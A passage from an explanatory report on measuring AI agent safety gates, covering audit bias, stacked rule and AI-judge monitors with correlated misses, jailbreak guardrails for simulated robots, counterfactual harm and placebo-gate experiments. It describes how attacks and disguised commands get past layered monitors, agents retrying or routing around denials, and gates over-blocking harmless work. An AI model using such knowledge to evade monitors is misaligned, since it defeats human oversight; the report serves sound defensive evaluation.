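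In the running example, 2,850 of the 3,000 rejections are false alarms, so the gate's precision is 5%. Suppose that a tenth of the people with harmless proposals appeal, as do 3 of the 150 people with hazardous ones, and that the operator decides every appeal correctly. It then overturns 285 of 288 appeals, or 99%. If it takes that as the false-alarm rate for all rejections, it estimates a precision of 1%, which is too low because people with a good case appeal more often. If it instead divides the 285 by all 3,000 rejections, it gets a false-alarm rate of 9.5% and a precision of about 90%, which is too high because most people never appeal.

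Decisions made by default can distort the figures further. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, issued more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026. RTÉ reports that the centre could review the content in nearly 3,000 of these and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those it reviewed. In most of the others, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. The centre's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) reports that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about account suspensions. Counting all the default decisions as platform errors would raise the rate from 59% to nearly 90%. The same practice may have inflated a figure in the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which reports that 84.4% of concluded out-of-court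 cases went against the platform.

The 59% includes misses, so it is not a rate of wrongful removals. About 1,400 of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, and the centre overturned 70% of those decisions, according to Euronews (2026). Excluding these 1,400 cases leaves about 1,600, of which the centre overturned roughly half. The 70% is not a miss rate, because it covers only posts that somebody had reported and then pursued.

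Meta avoids the bias that comes from who chooses to appeal by having reviewers label samples of the content it has acted on. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. These figures are far from the appeals figures, but the samples, content and judges also differ. Meta's labellers apply Meta's reading of its own rules, and the company acknowledges that they sometimes make mistakes.

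Precision also does not measure how many people are affected. Meta reports that its rate of mistakes stayed consistent in the fourth quarter of 2025 while the number of false positives more than doubled. It now also publishes an estimate of that number, which Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines as the number of harmless items its systems or reviewers wrongly removed.

### Hiding the gate's verdict from reviewers

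An audit with a good sample can still give biased estimates if reviewers know what the gate decided. They may look for reasons to agree with a rejection and read allowed proposals less carefully. Suppose the reviewers of the 600 proposals therefore mislabel 5% of the harmless rejections as hazards and overlook one of the two hazards the gate allowed. Their deference would raise estimated precision from 5% to about 10%, and estimated recall from 81% to 94%, with no improvement in the gate itself.

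The operator should therefore mix rejected and allowed proposals in one queue and hide the gate's verdict and score from reviewers. Reviewers also need the same quality of evidence for both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better confirming test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both recall and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). An operator would make this mistake by having experts examine the rejected proposals and a small model quickly check the allowed ones.

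Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a blind audit when they searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. A simple text search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of these. To estimate what the search had missed, the model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports. People then labelled a sample, stratified by the model's probabilities, without seeing its answers. After correcting for errors at both steps, Rafe and Das estimated 5,467 crashes, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

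It is easier to blind reviewers with crash reports than with an agent's log, because a crash report reads the same whether or not the search flagged it. An agent's log continues with a result if the gate allowed the action, or with a denial and a new attempt if it did not. To hide the gate's decision from reviewers, the operator has to end each record at the proposal. If reviewers need to know what the action would have done, the operator can replay both rejected and allowed actions in the same sandbox and attach the results in the same format.

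## What each gate adds when several are stacked

An audit measures one gate, but many systems pass a proposal through several. The stack's error rates depend on how the operator combines the gates and on whether the gates miss the same hazards.

### Two ways to combine gates

If any gate can reject a proposal, adding gates reduces misses, because a hazard gets through only if every gate misses it. It also increases false alarms, because a harmless proposal has to pass every gate. If a second gate must instead confirm each rejection, false alarms fall, because both gates would have to flag the same harmless proposal, but misses rise, because a hazard gets through if either gate misses it.

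Suppose the operator in the running example adds a second gate with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the two gates make independent errors.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Harmless proposals rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate alone | 35 | 2,850 | 5% |
| Either gate can reject | 14 | about 3,198 | 5% |
| Both gates must reject | 95 | about 143 | 39% |

The same added gate either removes more than half of the misses or removes 95% of the false alarms, depending on the arrangement.

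Auto mode's two-stage classifier uses confirmation, since an action is blocked only if the slower stage agrees with the fast filter. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together:

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

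Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would block 850, and the slower stage clears 810 of those. Out of 100 overeager actions, the filter flags about 93, and the slower stage releases about 10 of those. Anthropic instructs the filter to err towards blocking, which makes sense because the slower stage reviews only the actions that the filter flags.

The two stages receive the same input except for the final instruction. The extra misses probably come from the errors about consent described earlier, since only the slower stage reasons about whether something the user said counts as approval.

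Auto mode also has a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The probe is not a gate, because it does not reject anything, but to succeed, a planted instruction has to get past it, mislead the agent and then produce an action that the classifier allows. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than getting past either layer alone, though it does not report how often attacks get past both.

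### When miss rates multiply

The usual argument for layered defence is that miss rates multiply. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the example of a rule layer that misses 13.4% of hazards and an AI judge that misses 10.5%. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 0.134 × 0.105, or 1.4%.

Independence here means that the hazards one gate misses are no harder than average for the other. That is a strong assumption, because a disguised command may well fool both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two gates that judge the same input:

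joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the gates' misses. With ρ = 0, the formula reduces to p₁p₂. Two gates that each miss 10.5% would jointly miss 1.1% at ρ = 0 and 5.2% at ρ = 0.43. At ρ = 1 they would miss 10.5%, so the second gate would add nothing.

### Yang's test of rules and AI judges

Yang's October 2026 study measured this overlap for gates on agents' actions. It used 1,119 labelled actions: 560 that should be blocked, 379 that should be allowed, and 180 that deserved only a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates. The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, read each action's text and parameters but not the written description of the case, which Yang hid because it often revealed the answer.

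| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Adding Haiku to Opus was worthwhile because it cut missed hazards from 59 to 29. But adding the rule layer cut them to 7, even though the rule layer alone is less accurate than Haiku alone.

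To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates, which for two gates is √(p₁p₂). For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the result is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. Two judges therefore do the work of about one and a third independent ones. For the rule layer and Opus, the result is 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means that the gates shared fewer misses than chance predicts, which could easily be luck with only seven joint misses.

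The measure needs care when gates differ greatly in accuracy. It equals 1 when two gates have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same hazards. But Yang also tested a crude blocklist that misses 86% of hazards, and pairing it with a judge would give at least 1.83 even if the blocklist caught nothing the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result.

Two judges together were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rule layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Each pair that included the DeepSeek judge was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

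Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. Kohli calculated the 2.2 figure with the same correction for correlation used earlier for repeated test scenarios, so it is not directly comparable with Yang's equivalent layers.

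### How far Yang's result carries

Yang's finding about the rule layer is the less secure of the two main findings. Of the 560 hazards, 473 came from two sets of cases that Yang's project had used to tune or patch the rules. The rule layer missed about 6% of the hazards in those sets, but 53% of the remaining 87, which came mostly from cloud computing and software infrastructure. Its overlap with the judges still looked smaller on those 87, but there were too few cases to be sure. Yang also tested the gates on another team's collection of risky shell commands, and every gate missed most of them. On that collection, pairs of gates that included the rule layer were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

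Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but a formal test could not establish that the two were independent.

People or language models wrote the cases in advance, and no attacker adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then try to fool the judge. Yang is also the study's only author and developed the rule layer, but lists seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis.

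It is unclear from the study why the judges miss the same hazards. They may share a blind spot, or some hazards may be hard for any gate. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how misses and difficulty are scored. The cause matters to operators because a differently built judge could catch hazards missed through a shared blind spot, but might do no better on hazards that are hard for any gate.

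Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into the same problem with seven safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They ran one attack three times on a model without safeguards, and it succeeded on largely the same harmful requests each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than that in the requests on which attacks succeeded, so the requests alone could explain the overlap.

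### Why a more accurate gate can add nothing

Yang added a pack of cloud-related rules to the rule layer, which cut the layer's own miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. (These figures count requests for human review as misses, so the starting rate is slightly above 13.4%.) But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the stack missed exactly the same hazards with the new rules as without them.

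On the cloud cases, the pack caught 15 more hazards, but all four judges had already caught every one. The few verdicts it changed elsewhere also concerned hazards that any three judges together would have stopped. The pack therefore improved the rule layer without catching anything the judges would have missed. This was only one pack, and Yang warns against concluding that new rules always duplicate the judges.

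The crude blocklist missed 86% of hazards, but it caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed. The full rule layer caught 17 to 28 that a trio had missed, depending on the trio, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues similarly that, across safety research as a whole, techniques that fail in different ways often deserve priority over more reliable ones that fail together.

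### Whether sending a case to a human counts as a catch

Yang's gates could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 hazards, and the other judges for between 2 and 17. Yang calculated every result twice, counting "review" first as a catch and then as a miss, and lists five conclusions that changed:

| Finding | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
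|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Hazards it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with each Claude judge | 1.40, 1.40, 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five changes as reversals, though some are changes of degree. In all five, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better, because it got credit for work it had passed to someone else.

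The right score lies between the two and depends on the person who receives the case. If that person stops a share h of the escalated hazards, then:

hazards missed = hazards allowed + hazards escalated × (1 − h)

GPT-5.5 allowed 8 hazards outright and escalated 47. If the reviewer stops half of the escalated hazards, about 31 or 32 hazards get through in total, a miss rate of 5.6%. Evaluators should measure h, the share of escalated hazards that the reviewer stops, rather than assume it is close to 1. Anthropic says that in its tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

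The choice can matter far more than it did for Yang. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, CASCADE, which checks text passing between a language model and its tools. If referrals to a person count as rejections, CASCADE has a recall of 94.77% and a false-alarm rate of 11.70%. If only outright denials count, its recall is 0.80% and its false-alarm rate is 1.51%. The higher recall mostly reflects how often CASCADE referred cases to a person, which it did for 68.5% of the test cases.

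Adding a local language model to review some of the referrals did not change recall or the false-alarm rate under the first way of counting. But the model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, of which 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless, and shortened the queue for human review by 44%.

### What one more gate is worth

When any gate can reject, adding a gate changes the outcome only for proposals that the rest of the stack would have allowed. Its benefit is therefore the hazards that only it catches, and its cost is the false alarms that only it adds. Suppose the operator in the running example is choosing between two invented gates:

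| Candidate | Recall alone | Hazards only it catches | False alarms only it adds | New false alarms per extra hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI judge | 81% | 5 | 400 | 80 |
| A small rule set | 14% | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

The rule set is clearly the better addition, although it would do very badly if each gate were tested alone. For a gate that confirms rejections, the benefit is instead the false alarms it removes, and the drawback is the hazards it releases. In both cases, some of the hazards counted would have done no harm.

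When gates make different mistakes, fewer hazards get past all of them, but their false alarms may also overlap less and so add up. In Yang's data, the rule layer wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17. Adding the rule layer to Opus would catch 52 more of the 560 hazards but also reject about 7% of harmless actions that Opus would have allowed. If those rates held in traffic with 1% hazards, there would be about 70 more false alarms for each extra hazard caught. This estimate is rough because the harmless actions came from only two of Yang's three sets.

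Combining separate results can also give the wrong answer when gates affect one another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the model refused between 8% and 39% of harmless prompts with a single safeguard in place. It refused 60% of the prompts under at least one safeguard, but 83% with all seven running together. Two of the safeguards alter what the model reads or how it answers, and the combination produced refusals that no safeguard had produced alone. The protection was also weaker than expected. Attacks on the six safeguards other than the strongest succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 47% predicted from their separate results.

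An operator therefore has to test the whole stack with and without the gate, and the result can depend on how the gate is removed. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined another of their systems, BARBICAN, in which a classifier judges only the borderline inputs, 7,453 of 25,000 in their test. Switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions if the system treated those inputs as allowed, 135 if it left them unresolved, and 12 if it used its normal fallback for an unavailable classifier.

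The researchers then left the classifier in place and fixed its output, first to "malicious" every time and then to "benign" every time. Only 152 decisions differed between the two runs, and all 152 were attacks. BARBICAN's other rules blocked the remaining borderline inputs regardless of the classifier's output, so a perfect classifier there could not have done better than one that always output "malicious". When they substituted a much stronger classifier, the results hardly changed.

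## How much harm a rejection prevents or causes

Some hazardous actions that a gate rejects would not have led to harm. An action might have failed, someone might have reversed it, or a later check might have stopped it. A rejection can itself cause harm, for example by blocking an urgent repair.

### From attempts to effects

To learn how often hazards lead to harm, researchers have to let some hazards go ahead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, using a simulated household where an AI agent controls a virtual robot. They used five jailbreak methods to disguise 300 unsafe instructions, which covered risks such as fire and poisoning. For each attempt, they recorded whether a guardrail intervened and whether the harm happened in the simulator.

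When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attempts led to harm. The rest may have been harmless partly because the agent was not very competent, since it completed only 64.8% of safe tasks. A more competent agent would probably cause harm in more of the attempts, so each correct rejection would prevent more harm on average.

The last column below divides the fall in harm by the number of interventions.

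| Guardrail | Attempts in which it intervened | Attempts that led to harm | Fall in harm per 100 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – |
| RoboSafe (checks each action) | 92.8% | 5.8% | 45 |
| MADRA (several models debate the instruction) | 77.9% | 13.4% | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (reads the instruction's text) | 60.0% | 20.1% | 46 |
| RoboGuard (checks the plan and can send it back) | 18.0% | 23.9% | 133 |

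For three of the guardrails, every 100 interventions prevented about 45 harms, close to the rate at which hazards succeeded with no guardrail. With RoboGuard, fewer attempts led to harm than its interventions alone could explain. Even if every intervention had prevented a harm, 29.8% of attempts should still have led to harm, but only 23.9% did. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the agent plan again. When a revised plan passed, the benchmark probably counted the attempt as one that got past the guardrail. An evaluator who looked only at RoboGuard's interventions would badly underrate it.

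An intervention can also come too late. Under one of the five attacks, 4.35% of attempts against RoboSafe led to harm, although RoboSafe failed to intervene in only 4.01%. In at least one case, then, harm occurred despite an intervention. RoboSafe judges each action just before the robot performs it, so earlier actions may already have caused the harm.

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it stopped 91% of safe instructions and 92.8% of unsafe ones, so a gate that rejected nine in ten instructions at random would have done nearly as well.

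*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) seems to show a similar gap between attempts and effects, but its figures are harder to interpret. Language models controlled a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in some runs and allowed them in others. On tasks that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

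Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. However, the 41% comes from the runs in which the bank blocked nothing, so enforcement cannot explain the gap. The gap may be an artefact of how they counted, because they describe 50 scenarios per condition but give a sample of 100 for this comparison. If 41 of the 50 runs under each regime contained an attempted violation, pooling them would give 82 attempts in 100 runs. The 41 that went through would then be all the attempts made in the runs without blocking.

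The model also seems to have behaved differently under the two regimes. In the study's example, the user asks for a transfer of $2,000. Under the blocking regime the model tries to send the full amount, but under the permissive one it sends $1,000 twice, which the rules also forbid. A cleaner test would copy the environment, then run the same proposed action in one copy and block it in the other.

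### The two outcomes of every proposal

Such a test would reveal both of a proposal's potential outcomes, which are what happens if the gate allows it and what happens if the gate rejects it. In normal use only one of them ever occurs. Together they sort proposals into four groups:

| | No harm if rejected | Harm if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm if allowed** | Rejection prevents harm | Harm either way |
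| **No harm if allowed** | Rejection causes harm | Harm neither way |

A rejection does not change whether harm happens if the blocked agent causes the same harm by another route, like the earlier agent that cancelled a computing job by editing a project file. It also makes no difference when the gate blocks a harmless search or an attempt to delete a file that does not exist, because no harm would happen with or without the rejection.

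A rejection causes harm when the blocked action would have protected someone. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays a security researcher's report that in a few test runs, auto mode blocked the agent's command to stop a malicious process.

In the running example, the gate correctly rejects 150 hazards. Suppose 60 of them would have caused harm if allowed, but 15 of those harms happen anyway by another route. Suppose also that 20 of the 2,850 false alarms cause harm.

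| Rejected proposals | Harm prevented | Harm either way | Harm caused | Harm neither way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 45 | 15 | 0 | 90 | 150 |
| Harmless proposals | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2,830 | 2,850 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 20 | 2,920 | 3,000 |

If the gate had allowed all 3,000 proposals it rejected, they would have led to 60 harms. With the gate there are 35, so it prevents a net 25. The 7,000 proposals it allows have the same outcome with or without it, so they do not affect the comparison.

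One rejection in 20 is correct, but only one in 67 prevents a harm. Because some false alarms cause harm, it takes 120 rejections to lower the total number of harms by one. False alarms are so numerous that a small increase in the share causing harm would erase this benefit. If 45 of them caused harm instead of 20, still fewer than one in 60, the gate would not reduce harm overall. These totals treat every harm as equally bad and leave out delay and lost work, which a later section covers.

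### Two formal definitions

The table relies on an intuitive idea of harm, that a rejection harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. The harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is:

harm = Σ P(y* would have followed the default action | a, x, y) × max(0, U(default, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

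The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The utility U measures how good an outcome is for the affected person. Each term is how much better off the person would have been with y*, multiplied by the probability of y* given what actually happened. The max(0, …) drops outcomes that would have left them worse off, which count towards a matching measure of benefit instead.

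Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with two treatments for a disease that half of untreated patients survive. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. The other cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction, whether or not they would have recovered without treatment.

| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Net gain over no treatment |
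|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures 60%, otherwise no effect | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Cures 80%, kills 20% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The treatments have the same survival rate, but only one of them kills people who would have lived without it. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility, so an analyst who sees only that difference cannot tell the treatments apart.

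Gates can differ in the same way. The gate in the running example prevents 45 harms and causes 20, while a more careful gate might prevent 25 and cause none, so both have a net benefit of 25. For someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the expected harm. The careful gate then scores 25, and the original scores 25 − 20λ. If λ is above 1.25, the original scores below zero, which is worse than having no gate.

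*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default utility, a level of welfare that serves as the standard for the case. In this account, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. "Strict harm" also requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

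In their main example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, slightly injuring the driver. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him. The driver claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the alert counts as an option, the harm was strict. A gate raises the same question of which alternatives count as options, because its designer could often have made it ask the user instead of rejecting the request.

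The choice of baseline matters in both accounts. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, yet the measured harm is zero if the standard prescription is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that the natural one here is no treatment. An operator could exploit the freedom to choose a default by picking "follow the blocking policy", since any rejection the policy required would then count as harmless.

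The baseline also determines whether the gate caused the harm from the 35 hazards it missed. If the default is to allow everything, the gate changed nothing in those cases and only failed to help. If the default is a competent human reviewer who would have stopped them, the gate caused whatever harm followed. Beckers and colleagues would ask what the people affected could expect. In their example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are a normal part of income, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. By that reasoning, a company that advertises its gate as protection has a weaker case for calling a miss a mere failure to help.

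The accounts also differ on preemption, where one cause brings about a result that another would have produced anyway. Suppose a gate rejects an urgent security patch, and intruders then break into the server. If the gate had allowed the patch, a second gate would have rejected it. Under the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, the rejection did no harm, because the break-in would have happened either way. They can also calculate "path-specific" harm, which here would ignore the first gate's effect on the second. By that measure, the rejection was harmful.

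Beckers and colleagues conclude that the rejection was harmful without using a separate measure. Their test of causation lets an analyst hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the second gate rejected nothing. Given that fact, allowing the patch would have saved the server, so the first gate's rejection caused the break-in. They criticize their rivals for having no principled way to choose which paths to ignore. Richens and colleagues object in turn that holding facts fixed can lead an analyst to blame people for outcomes they could not have changed. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, who would have been shot whatever the officer did, and under the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier.

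The basic formula is better for counting how many harms a gate averts, since a harm that would have happened anyway does not change the total. The causal account is more useful for assigning responsibility after an incident, because under the basic formula two gates that would each have rejected the patch could both escape blame.

### What data can identify

Both definitions depend on what would have happened to the same proposal under a different decision, and outcome data reveal this only in part. Suppose an experiment finds that 4% of proposals lead to harm without a gate and 3% with it. (The next section covers how to run such an experiment.) The net effect is one percentage point. But the harms seen without the gate are a mixture of those it would prevent and those that happen either way, and the harms seen with it are a mixture of those it causes and those that happen either way:

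harm prevented + harm either way = 4%

harm caused + harm either way = 3%

Two equations are not enough to determine the three unknowns. The share of cases that end in harm whether or not the gate rejects can be anything from 0% to 3%, and this range limits the share in which a rejection prevents harm and the share in which it causes harm.

| Assumption | Harm either way | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
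|---|---|---|---|
| The gate never causes harm | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 0.12% | 3.88% | 2.88% |
| No proposal leads to harm either way | 0% | 4% | 3% |

A larger experiment would measure the 4% and the 3% more precisely, but it would not narrow these ranges. For outcomes that are simply harm or no harm, the general limits are:

harm prevented ≤ the smaller of (harm rate without the gate, no-harm rate with it)

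harm caused ≤ the smaller of (no-harm rate without the gate, harm rate with it)

When the true figure for harm caused is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using its upper limit, because a decision that is acceptable at the limit is also acceptable below it. This would mean assuming that the gate in the experiment causes harm on 3% of proposals, which is very pessimistic.

The table's top row assumes that the gate never causes harm, meaning that no proposal would have been safe without the gate but leads to harm with it. This is a form of monotonicity. Under this assumption, the gate prevents harm on exactly 1% of proposals. Outcome rates cannot confirm the assumption, but a single clear counterexample can refute it, and the denied cleanup command suggests that counterexamples exist. The operator may find it easier to defend the weaker assumption that the gate causes harm on at most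 0.5% of proposals, in which case the gate must prevent harm on between 1% and 1.5%.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied the same problem in software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. An expert who would have been right alone may be wrong with the software, most obviously when the shortlist leaves out the right answer. The researchers show that how often this happens can be calculated from data under one assumption: for every expert and every case, shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a success into a failure. Nobody can check this assumption, because that would require seeing how the same expert would answer the same case with each list under otherwise identical conditions. A version of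 the assumption that applies only to average success rates can be tested, but it gives a range instead of a single figure.

Dividing proposals into types can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the proposals are deletions, which lead to harm 8% of the time without the gate and never with it. The other half are repairs, which never lead to harm without the gate but do so 6% of the time with it. The average harm rates are still 4% without the gate and 3% with it, but no proposal can lead to harm in both cases. The gate must therefore prevent harm on 4% of all proposals and cause it on 3%. The operator could remove all the harm the gate causes by exempting repairs.

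### Should individual counterfactuals guide decisions?

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argue that nobody should base decisions on how the two outcomes combine in an individual case. They think a decision-maker needs only the probability of each outcome under each option, given the available information about the case. They would approve of exempting repairs, because the operator can see which proposals are repairs and measure how they turn out. But if two gates led to the same total number of harms, they would not prefer one that prevents 25 and causes none over one that prevents 45 and causes 20.

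Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud raise similar doubts in medicine, where the choice of definition can change which treatment a doctor should give. Avoiding counterfactual harm can also increase total harm. Suppose a gate prevented 50 harms and caused 20, a net reduction of 30. With a λ above 0.25, an operator would prefer the gate that prevents 25 and causes none, accepting five more harms overall to avoid causing any.

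Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl reply that patients do care whether a treatment might kill them when they would otherwise have lived. They also argue that data can partly answer the question, because researchers can combine experiments with records of what people choose. Suppose again that harm follows 4% of proposals without a gate and 3% with it, but only 1% when users decide for each proposal whether to switch the gate on. Proposals that lead to harm both with and without the gate would do so whatever users chose, so they make up at most 1% of the total. The gate must therefore prevent harm on at least 3% of proposals and cause it on at least 2%. These bounds hold only if the proposals are of the same kind in all three settings.

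Richens and colleagues argue mathematically for using counterfactuals. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and observed outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some environment. An action is needlessly harmful if it does more counterfactual harm than an alternative for no gain in expected utility. Their proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of counterfactual harm. An objective based only on those statistics ranks the actions the same way in all of these environments, so it must be wrong in at least one. However, the proof also supports Dawid and Senn's position, because a decision-maker could not use outcome data to determine which of the environments they were in.

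An analyst needs a causal model to avoid harm in practice. Richens and colleagues used one fitted to clinical trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Few doctors would refuse that trade if the model is right. But the 90% depends on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at zero, and the trials did not measure both responses for any patient.

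For most gates, an operator can respect much of the moral distinction without counterfactuals. If a gate prevents harm to strangers but harms users who asked for something harmless, counting the two groups' harms separately would show the tradeoff between them. Counterfactuals matter more when the same group bears both kinds of harm. A range such as 1% to 4% is then probably the most precise estimate the operator can honestly report.

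### Vetoes that happen only once

Some of the most important rejections happen only once, so evaluators cannot compare the rate of harm with and without the veto. For example, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

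The four groups still help organise the argument. Someone who believes that the veto prevented harm has to explain how the model's behaviour in tests would have led to damage outside testing, despite the safeguards around the model. They also have to explain why the same damage will not happen anyway, for instance through a competitor's model or OpenAI's own internal use. Someone who believes that the veto caused harm has to identify people who are worse off without the model, such as users who now rely on a less capable one. Both have to choose a baseline, such as releasing the model in October as planned or releasing it later with better controls.

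People can attach probabilities to these claims, but the numbers would be judgements, not measured rates. Suppose a well-informed observer puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% if OpenAI releases the model and 4% if it does not. By the earlier limits, the chance that the veto prevents an incident is between 6% and 10%, and the chance that it causes one is between 0% and 4%.

Later events would provide little evidence about who was right. If OpenAI withholds the model and a year passes without a serious incident, the observer's estimate of the chance that the veto prevented one would rise only slightly, to between 6.3% and 10.4%, because the observer already expected a 90% chance of no incident even with the release.

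## Comparing a system with and without its gate

To measure how much harm a gate averts, an evaluator has to run the same system on the same tasks with the gate on and with it off. The evaluator does this in a simulator or a copy of the real environment, where a hazard can unfold without hurting anyone.

Comparing harm rates with and without the gate takes many runs when harm is rare. If 4% of runs lead to harm without the gate and 3% with it, as in the earlier example, an evaluator needs about 5,300 independent runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were a tenth as high, the evaluator would need about 55,000 in each arm. Using the same tasks in both arms usually reduces the number of runs needed, because some tasks are much riskier than others and pairing removes that source of noise.

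### Adding a placebo gate

A fall from 4% to 3% does not prove that the gate can recognise hazards. Any gate that interrupts an agent reduces how much the agent does, and a denial may make the agent more careful afterwards, even if the denied action was safe.

A placebo gate separates these effects. It rejects as often as the real gate but picks its rejections at random. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tasks in each of three arms:

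| Arm | Runs that lead to harm |
|---|---|
| No gate | 400 |
| Placebo gate | 360 |
| Real gate | 300 |

Installing the real gate prevents 100 harms. The placebo prevents 40, so interruption alone accounts for 40 of the 100, and the other 60 depend on what the real gate rejects. If the placebo had prevented all 100, the real gate's selection of what to reject would have added nothing, even though the system was safer with the gate than without it. The evaluator also has to record how many tasks the agent completes in each arm, because a gate can prevent harm simply by stopping the agent from doing its work.

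Evaluators can build a placebo by measuring how often the real gate rejects each type of action, then rejecting actions of that type at random at the same rate, with similar denial messages. As with the random release of rejections, the placebo should decide only once for each action, or the agent could get past it by trying again.

If the no-gate arm removes the gate entirely, the comparison measures the effect of the whole installation, including any caution the agent shows because it knows about the gate. If the arm instead keeps the gate but makes it approve everything, the comparison isolates the effect of the gate's verdicts.

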